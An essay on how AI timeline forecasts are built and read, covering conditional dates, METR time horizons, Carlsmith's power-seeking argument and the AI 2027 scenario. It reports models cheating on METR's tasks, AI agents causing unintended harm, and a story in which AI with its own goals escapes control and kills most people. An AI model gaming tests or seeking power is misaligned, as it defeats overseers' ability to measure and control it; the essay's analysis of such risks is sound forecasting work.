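If Halstead gives the model an 80% chance of being right, q must be 20%. If he gives it only a 50% chance, q must be 50%. He can't give it more than about 86%, because q would then have to be negative. He published neither number, so a reader can't tell whether he mostly trusts the model and expects much slower progress if it fails, or has serious doubts about it but thinks that even a wrong model's date may not be far off. (No model of AI research is exactly right. "Right" here means that its probabilities are the ones a sensible person would adopt.)

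He gave reasons for both an earlier and a later date. Early results from P-Zero Research suggested that one of Anthropic's models was already as good as human experts at choosing which experiments to run, at least on tasks with checkable answers. He also expected companies to spend more on computing than the forecasting model assumed. Both would bring the date forward. But he thought that AI's poor judgement or the difficulty of aligning it might slow progress, and he expected unforeseen problems to cause further delay. He lowered both figures, so he must have given more weight to the reasons for delay.

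Lifland had made a larger correction in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). With his settings, the model's median for automated coding was late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and because data might run short. He also moved the date by which automated coding was 90% likely from 2062 to 2085. Later dates fit his experience with an earlier model, which had given December 2028 for a similar milestone when his instinct was 2030. He had come to think his instinct was closer.

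In November 2026 Lifland revised in the opposite direction, moving his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report. So the possibility that a model is wrong doesn't always justify a later date. Lifland had recognized this in 2025 on a different question. Because the model left out the possibility that AI would speed up the design and manufacture of chips, he raised the chance of superintelligence within three years of automated coding from 43% to 60%.

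Agreement between several methods can make a model look better tested than it is. In August the group had three ways to estimate how capable AI must be before it can take over the coding. One used METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, another used the revenue of AI companies, and the third used "uplift", or how many times faster AI makes programmers' work. All three gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But within each author's forecast, the same person had chosen the settings for all three methods and the same model turned them into dates, so a mistake in the shared part would affect every result. The authors acknowledged that they might have unconsciously picked settings that confirmed their views.

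Some people accept the model's evidence but reject one of its assumptions. In November Lifland and colleagues put the chance of "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work, at 35% to 65% before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR studied only how far AI is automating AI research. The model treats the next step, from AI that is superhuman at research to AI that beats experts at almost everything, as one more milestone of the same kind. Many people who forecast later dates think that step will take much longer, for instance because AI companies will have to collect data in other fields, so the METR report gives them no reason to change their minds. A reader who accepts a 50% chance if the model is right about this step and almost no chance if it is wrong, and who thinks the two equally likely, would put the overall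 chance at about 25%.

### A date that assumes AGI will arrive

The Forecasting Research Institute's median year of 2050 for AGI is conditional on most of its expert panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. This is a different kind of condition because it concerns the predicted event itself. It excludes every future in which AGI never arrives, arrives after 2100, or arrives without convincing most of the panel in time.

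A condition such as "given that it happens before 2100" can make a very unlikely event look fairly close. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 1% chance of happening before 2100 and thinks every year until then is equally likely. Under that condition, her median year is about 2063, although she is 99% sure the event won't happen before 2100.

The effect on the panel's date is smaller, because its median expert gave the condition an 80% chance of being met. If one forecaster held all the panel's median views, we could multiply each of her conditional figures by 0.8.

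| By the year | Chance, given agreement before 2100 | Chance, counting every future |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

She thinks AGI, in the panel's sense, will probably not have arrived by 2050. Her unconditional median is the year in which the last column reaches 50%, which happens when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so if the chance rises steadily between them, the year is 2057 or 2058. A newspaper that reported "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be giving a date about seven years earlier than her median.

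The panel's medians need not combine in this way, however, because the expert with the median view on one question may have an extreme view on the other. Here is an invented panel of three with the same two medians.

| Expert | Agreement before 2100 | AGI by 2050, given agreement | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Second | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Third | 95% | 90% | 86% |
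| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

The median expert here gives AGI by 2050 a 30% chance, not 40%. If the three conditional figures were 30%, 90% and 50% instead, the first two medians would stay the same, but the median chance of AGI by 2050 would rise to 48%. To get the right answer for a real panel, researchers have to multiply each expert's two figures before taking the median.

### What other dates cover

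The research group AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey of AI researchers that produced median dates of 2047 and 2116 for different definitions. To get the earlier date, it asked respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told them to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". This assumption excludes futures in which a world war or an economic collapse stops research. It is less clear whether it excludes a treaty that slows AI down. A researcher who would welcome the treaty might not call it a negative disruption and so would include it in her estimate, while a colleague who opposed it might leave it out. Respondents also gave very different dates, as the AI Futures Project points out, depending on whether they were asked for the probability of a milestone by a certain year or the year in which it would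 reach a certain probability.

Metaculus asks when somebody will have devised, tested and publicly announced the first general AI system, so a secret system does not count. The rules list several tests, including a long conversation with judges and the assembly of a model car, but they make no exception for war or regulation. If a treaty delays AI by ten years, everyone who forecast an early date gets a bad score. The Metaculus date is therefore unconditional, and of these forecasts it comes closest to a direct answer to the question of when general AI will arrive.

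| Forecast | Event | Futures it covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 (Halstead) | A leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding | Progress at full technical speed | 60% by January 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Those where it agrees before 2100 | Median 2050 |
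| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply | No major negative disruption of science | Median 2047 |
| Metaculus | A publicly announced system passes a set of tests | All | Changes daily |

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project cited a figure of 50% by 2030 from a site that combines Metaculus questions with prediction markets on Manifold. Each question has its own definition and rules, so the average isn't a forecast for any single event. Zvi distinguishes several more events that people mean by "timelines", including the first large effects on the physical world and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. Two people who expect the same course of events could give dates ten years apart because they have different events in mind.

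Two forecasts can disagree even after allowing for their different conditions. The November forecast concerned AI that can automate all white-collar work, which is fairly close to the Institute's definition of AGI, since both leave out physical tasks. The least confident member of the AI Futures Project gave such AI a 35% chance of arriving before 2028, assuming no substantial slowdown. If that condition has a 60% chance of holding, the unconditional probability is at least 21%. The forecaster with the panel's median views doesn't reach 20% until 2039. The two forecasters would therefore still disagree if they used the same condition. Some of the gap may come from news, because the Institute published its results five months before METR's report.

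### When a model cheats on its test

Forecasters also make assumptions about measurement, which can affect a forecast date as much as politics does. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR gave figures of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not regard these figures as robust.

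Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task, succeeding without cheating in 40, failing without cheating in 30, and cheating in 30. An evaluator gets a success rate of 40% if she counts cheating as failure, 70% if she counts it as success, and 57% (40 out of 70) if she leaves out the attempts that involved cheating. These three counting methods are the three ways to attach an assumption to a forecast, where the assumption is "the model did not cheat".

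Leaving out the attempts where the model cheated assumes that it would have done as well on those as on the others. If it cheats mainly when a task is too hard for it, 57% is too high. Counting every case of cheating as a failure could make the figure too low, because the model might have managed some of those tasks honestly. A company that wants to hand work over to AI may still prefer the lowest figure, since it gains nothing from a faked result. Someone who wants to know what the model is capable of would have to run the tests again in a way that prevents cheating, because neither figure measures that.

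A modest change in the success rate can produce a much larger change in the time horizon. Suppose each doubling of a task's length lowers the success rate by five points. If a different rule for cheating then raises the rate by 23 points at every length, the time horizon, which is the task length at which the rate falls to 50%, doubles 4.6 times and becomes 24 times as long. That is about the ratio of 270 hours to 11.3 hours.

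Forecasts that extrapolate the time horizon are subject to the same uncertainty. If the horizon doubles every four months, it takes about 18 months to grow from 11.3 hours to 270 hours. How cheating is counted could therefore shift the forecast by about a year and a half, far more than OpenAI's 25 days of pauses.

In August the AI Futures Project gave most weight to uplift, partly because it is clearer how much uplift AI would need to take over the coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, and that it would be able to replace them when it made them about 20 times as fast. He expected the uplift minus one, which was 1 in August, to double every five months. The simple version of the calculation is

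months until automated coding = 5 × log₂(19 / (current uplift − 1))

With an uplift of 2, this gives 21 months, or about May 2028. But nobody knows the current uplift precisely. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in April, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, and it gives a date in spring 2030. METR thought its result was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees may overestimate the uplift, since they have reasons to believe in their product.

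The November forecast also depends on a measurement. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the estimate of Anthropic's pace rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the old rate if it includes models that the company has used internally but not released. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that there had been one sudden jump rather than a lasting acceleration. Naam blames the gap between benchmarks and ordinary work partly on evaluators' preference for tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. On OpenAI's own research tasks, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. A forecaster who writes "if the time horizon keeps doubling every four months" should therefore specify which tasks she means and how she will count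 cheating.

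## AI forecasts made of many steps or a detailed story

Some well-known AI forecasts combine many claims. A forecaster may list the steps that lead to an outcome and multiply their probabilities, or tell a story in which each event leads to the next. Either kind of forecast is true only if all its parts are true, so it can't be more likely than its least likely part. People tend to overestimate the probability of a detailed story but underestimate that of a long list of steps.

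### Why a detailed story seems likely

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year. A suspension could happen with or without an invasion, so the two events together can't be more likely than a suspension. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the suspension.

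Tversky and Kahneman (1983) reported this mistake in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* and named it the conjunction fallacy. Their most famous example is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought Linda was more likely to be "a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" than to be "a bank teller".

Critics such as the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer object that the students may have understood the question differently. Someone who sees the two options side by side may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, or take "probable" to mean "plausible". Tversky and Kahneman had tried replacing the shorter option with "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still made the mistake. But wording does affect how many people make this kind of mistake. When they asked what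 percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of people gave a higher figure for the second. When they asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, only 25% did.

Nobody in Istanbul saw both versions, so Gigerenzer's objection doesn't explain the result there, and the result doesn't show that any one analyst contradicted herself. Thinking about Poland may have reminded people of a route to a diplomatic crisis that the other group had overlooked, in which case that group's estimate of 0.14% was too low. Likewise, someone who reads a story about an AI takeover may be right to think a takeover is more likely than she did before, but she would be wrong to think it will probably happen the way the story describes.

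### Carlsmith's six premises

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe (one that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential) by 2070. His report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
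|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its own strategic position | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways than to build AI that does but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
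| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The first two figures multiply to 52%. Multiplying that by the third gives 20.8%, then by the fourth 13.5%, by the fifth 5.4% and by the last 5.1%. Carlsmith rounded this to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Later events bear mainly on the first two premises. Companies now compete to sell AI that plans and carries out long tasks. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) cites a company announcement from September 2025 that Anthropic's coding agent was already bringing in over $500 million a year. Treating both premises as certain and leaving the other four figures unchanged gives a result of about 10%. In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, AI agents did serious harm that nobody had intended, but the damage was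 far below $1 trillion. Nothing has yet tested the last two premises.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used the same method to argue that AGI is a long way off. By "transformative AGI" they meant AI that can do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for no more than it costs to employ people. They listed ten necessary steps and again made each probability conditional on the earlier ones.

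| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn new tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 for an hour of human-level work | 16% |
| Companies make cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
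| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Economic depressions do not derail it | 95% |

The five technical steps multiply to 1.06%, and the chance of avoiding all five derailments is 38%. Multiplying the two gives 0.4%.

Some early evidence is available on a few of these steps. AI companies have made fast progress on algorithms since 2023, and the price of running a language model of a given ability has fallen steeply, though no model can yet do nearly all human work at any price. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were delays caused by AI itself, but they lasted only weeks, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had in mind delays long enough to prevent AGI by 2043. Progress in writing software is weak evidence about the supply of robots, and a war or a depression could come at any time before 2043.

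### The multiple-stage objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this method tends to give probabilities that are far too low, and calls the mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is an August 2015 article in which Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gives about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination.

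One win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but the figure may have been too low. In August 2015 someone might reasonably have given Trump an even chance of doing well in the final stage. But if he reached it, he would already have won several contests that sceptics expected him to lose, which would have shown them that he was a stronger candidate than they thought. His chance in the final stage, given success in the first five, should therefore have been well above 50%.

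Suppose an outcome needs five steps, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. Each step has a 90% chance of success if the problem is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. Before any step is attempted, each therefore has a 50% chance of success, and multiplying 50% by itself for all five steps gives 3%. But success at the first step is strong evidence that the problem is easy, so it raises the chance of success at the second step to 82%. If each step succeeds, the chance for each later one is 89% or 90%. Multiplying these conditional chances gives 30%, nearly ten times as much. A forecaster who says her figures are conditional may still make this mistake, because it is hard to imagine how much four successes would change her opinion of the fifth step.

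Yudkowsky adds that people who list steps often leave out other routes to the same outcome. His colleague Nate Soares argues in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive advanced AI, so a forecaster could list those instead and get a low probability of survival. If a forecaster gets 5% for catastrophe from one list and 5% for survival from the other, at least one list must be wrong. A forecaster can check her estimate by also listing the steps to the opposite outcome.

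We can test how much both published estimates depend on their inputs.

| Change | Carlsmith | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| Multiply every probability by 1.05 | 6.9% | 0.65% |
| Cut every chance of failure by a quarter | 13% | 2.9% |
| Cut every chance of failure by half | 29% | 12% |
| Add a separate route with a 5% chance | 9.9% | 5.4% |

Small changes to each step's probability don't affect the final estimate much, but moderate ones do, especially in the longer list. Halving the chance of failure at every step makes the ten-step estimate 30 times as high. A separate route to the same outcome with a 5% chance would add more to the total probability than the ten-step route does. Whether such a route exists depends on what the forecast covers. Carlsmith was estimating the risk from AI that seeks power, so a catastrophe in which people deliberately misuse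 AI would not count. Leaving it out is a mistake only if a reader takes his 5% as the total risk from AI.

People who use this method can reply that a critic should say which figure is wrong. If she halves every chance of failure, she raises the chance of cheap enough AI from 16% to 58%, and she would need a reason for that. They can also point out that to get a 10% chance from ten steps, she has to give the steps an average of about 79% each, and to get 50%, about 93% each.

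Breaking an outcome into steps can also produce a high probability. Soares reviewed Carlsmith's report, used the same six premises, and arrived at 77% or more. Comparing their figures for each premise shows where they disagree, which the totals alone would not. A forecaster who doesn't use steps has to estimate the total directly, and the Istanbul experiment suggests that a vivid story could easily mislead her. I would add steps only where the evidence for them differs, because each extra step is another chance to be too cautious.

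### What kind of forecast AI 2027 is

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a month-by-month story of how AI might develop. In the story, AI speeds up AI research through 2026 and takes over coding in early 2027, and China steals the leading American company's model. Later that year, after signs that the AI has goals of its own, a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending they decide against it, AI becomes far better than people at every mental task by the end of 2027, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone. In the other they slow down a little and keep control of the AI.

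In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, released in August 2026 but recorded some months earlier, Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but a detailed story gives other people specific claims to dispute, even if each detail is improbable. His team chose to write a detailed story and tried to make it as plausible as it could. It went with what it thought most likely on the big questions, such as when AI would take over research and how far governments would get involved, and accepted that many smaller details would be wrong. Lifland recalls giving the particular goals that the AI develops in the story a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

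Choosing the most likely event at every point would not have made *AI 2027* realistic either. Lifland imagines that each month has a 3% chance of something extraordinary. A story written that way would never include such an event, but the chance of at least one in the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 would be 1 − 0.97³³, or 63%. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few surprises, though critics could have mocked any particular one as far-fetched.

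Writing the story also showed the team which assumptions a good ending depended on. Lifland says they tried to write an ending in which humanity survives even if making AI safe takes much longer than a few months, but they could not find political assumptions that allowed this and seemed realistic. They thought the race ending was more likely than the slowdown ending, but included both partly because a single ending might have made them look too confident.

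The team has less confidence in the later parts of the story. It also runs exercises in which players act out the crisis, starting from April 2027 in the scenario. AI Futures Project's *About Us* explains that this is the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction", because governments might take extreme measures after that. The exercises have ended in many different ways, including a world war.

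### The most likely year and the median

Many readers took the title to mean that the authors expected superhuman AI in 2027. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the website saying they did not know when AGI would arrive. When they published, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later.

Both statements can be true because the most likely year can still have a low probability. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later decades. Her most likely year is 2027, but she thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI will arrive in another year, and her median is the end of 2029.

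This caveat dates from the forecast's launch, so it was not invented to excuse a late arrival. *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But the title reached far more people than the subtitle, and Lifland told AXRP that the name helped make people focus on the date more than the team had anticipated.

The confusion also made the authors seem to change their minds more than they had. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes several newspapers for comparing the old most likely year with a new median. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. In January 2026, it was December 2030, about two and a half years later if "2028" means the middle of that year. Measuring from 2027, the old most likely year, makes the delay look a year longer.

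Medians can also mislead when a forecast has several stages. In the interview, Lifland's median dates for automated coding and for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything were three years apart, but his median for the time between the two was only about 1.25 years. This is possible because either stage could take much longer than expected. Suppose each of two independent stages is equally likely to take one, two or six years. The median for each stage is two years, but the median for both together is seven years, not the four a reader would get by adding the medians, because there is a five in nine chance that at least one stage takes six years and brings the total to seven or more.

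### Grading a story by its pace

*AI 2027* has already failed as a claim that every event in its story would happen. In the story, China concentrates its AI research in one national project by mid-2026, and Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that this had apparently not happened. Counting the whole story as false because of one detail would tell us little about the rest of it, so the authors check whether events are going in roughly the direction they described, estimate how fast they are happening compared with the story, and adjust their forecasts to match.

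An assessment in February 2026 found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. The pace varied widely between measures. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on a set of programming problems would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

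If the pace stays constant, the calculation is simple:

time needed = time in the story / pace

In the story, superhuman AI arrives about 32 months after the publication date. At 65% of that pace, it would take 49 months and arrive in mid-2029. In August the authors raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, which would mean arrival between spring 2028 and early 2029. Kokotajlo moved his own forecast for automated coding one month earlier because of this evidence.

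These figures depended partly on the authors' choices. In February, averaging first within each category, such as revenue or computing power, gave 58% to 66%, while counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they thought less important than what AI can do. In August they dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The rise from 65% to between 70% and 90% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up.

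The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of average. On METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete, actual progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' model in which AI takes over coding in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they had published on the website. That curve contained an error.

Pace is a good test of whether trends in money, computing power and benchmark scores are continuing. It is a much weaker test of the events that made the story famous, because most of them aren't due yet. AI could keep improving at 80% of the predicted pace and turn out to be easy to control, or hit an obstacle just before it takes over research. Some of what has come true was also easy to predict. The AI Futures Project admits that its description of how companies train AI to follow written rules was already accurate when published.

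A constant pace is an assumption. In February the authors expected investment in computing power and researchers to grow more slowly, which would have moved the arrival of superhuman AI from mid-2029 to mid-2030. By November they feared a faster pace instead. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, given the speed-up they inferred from METR's report, reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, AI's contribution to the speed of research had been one of the measures furthest behind the story. The new estimate concerns one company and depends on how researchers interpret the evidence. METR warns in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could plausibly be read in more than one way.

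Kokotajlo had written such a story before, in August 2021, about how AI might develop up to 2026. He correctly predicted that AI would reason step by step in words and that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips. He was wrong about other things. For example, he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022, and the surge of AI propaganda he predicted had not come by 2025. This record is a reason to take his next story seriously, but it is only one case, and the earlier story did not cover AI taking over research.

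### titotal's criticism of the model

"AI 2027" came with a computer model meant to show that 2027 was a reasonable date. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as "titotal" argued that one assumption in the model largely determined its result. The model extended METR's measurements of AI's time horizon, which had been doubling every few months. It gave about 45% probability to steady doubling and another 45% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

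If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, then the total time for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. Suppose it starts at 15 minutes, and AI can take over coding when it reaches ten working years, which was Lifland's threshold. This takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months. If it had started at 15 *nanoseconds*, AI would have been 60 billion times further from the threshold, but would have reached it only eight months later. With steady doubling every 4.5 months, the same two starting points give about six years and about 20 years. (The full model also included a speed-up from AI doing research, which shortens all of these times.)

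titotal thought the authors had little evidence for such a powerful assumption. METR's data contained only 11 points, and titotal fitted two different accelerating curves to them almost equally well. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a time horizon of a few months. The original model also treated the 10% as certain. Another complaint was that a graph the authors had shared as a picture of their forecast did not come from the model at all. Lifland agreed, and this was the faulty curve that later gave the grade of 0.66.

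Lifland defends accelerating doublings. He expects AI to become better than people at tasks of any length, at which point its time horizon would have no limit. He also thinks that going from hundred-year tasks to five-hundred-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks. In the late 2025 version of the model, he gave accelerating doublings a probability of about 90% but allowed for a wide range of rates of acceleration. He told AXRP that deciding how sharply the curve should bend is very hard and may be one of the method's biggest limitations.

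The authors paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and corrected several of them. They still considered automated coding by 2027 a serious possibility, and asked what better model people should use. Lifland said in the interview that titotal had made some good points but was too dismissive of this kind of work. In July 2025 he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. By August 2026 the team preferred a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers, for which the rate of acceleration matters much less.

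The November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 doesn't settle this argument. It relies mostly on evidence from inside Anthropic that didn't exist in 2025, so it can't show that the old curve was justified. If the forecast comes true, the authors will have been right to treat 2027 as a serious possibility, but titotal may still have been right that their model was a poor reason to do so.

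titotal did not offer another model, and advised people to make plans that would work whatever AI does. Zvi, who takes the possibility of superintelligence in 2027 far more seriously, gives similar advice. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, and also bad if it has no fallback should the crucial events come later. He worries that some people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected course of events, which is more than the authors of *AI 2027* claimed when they chose the title.
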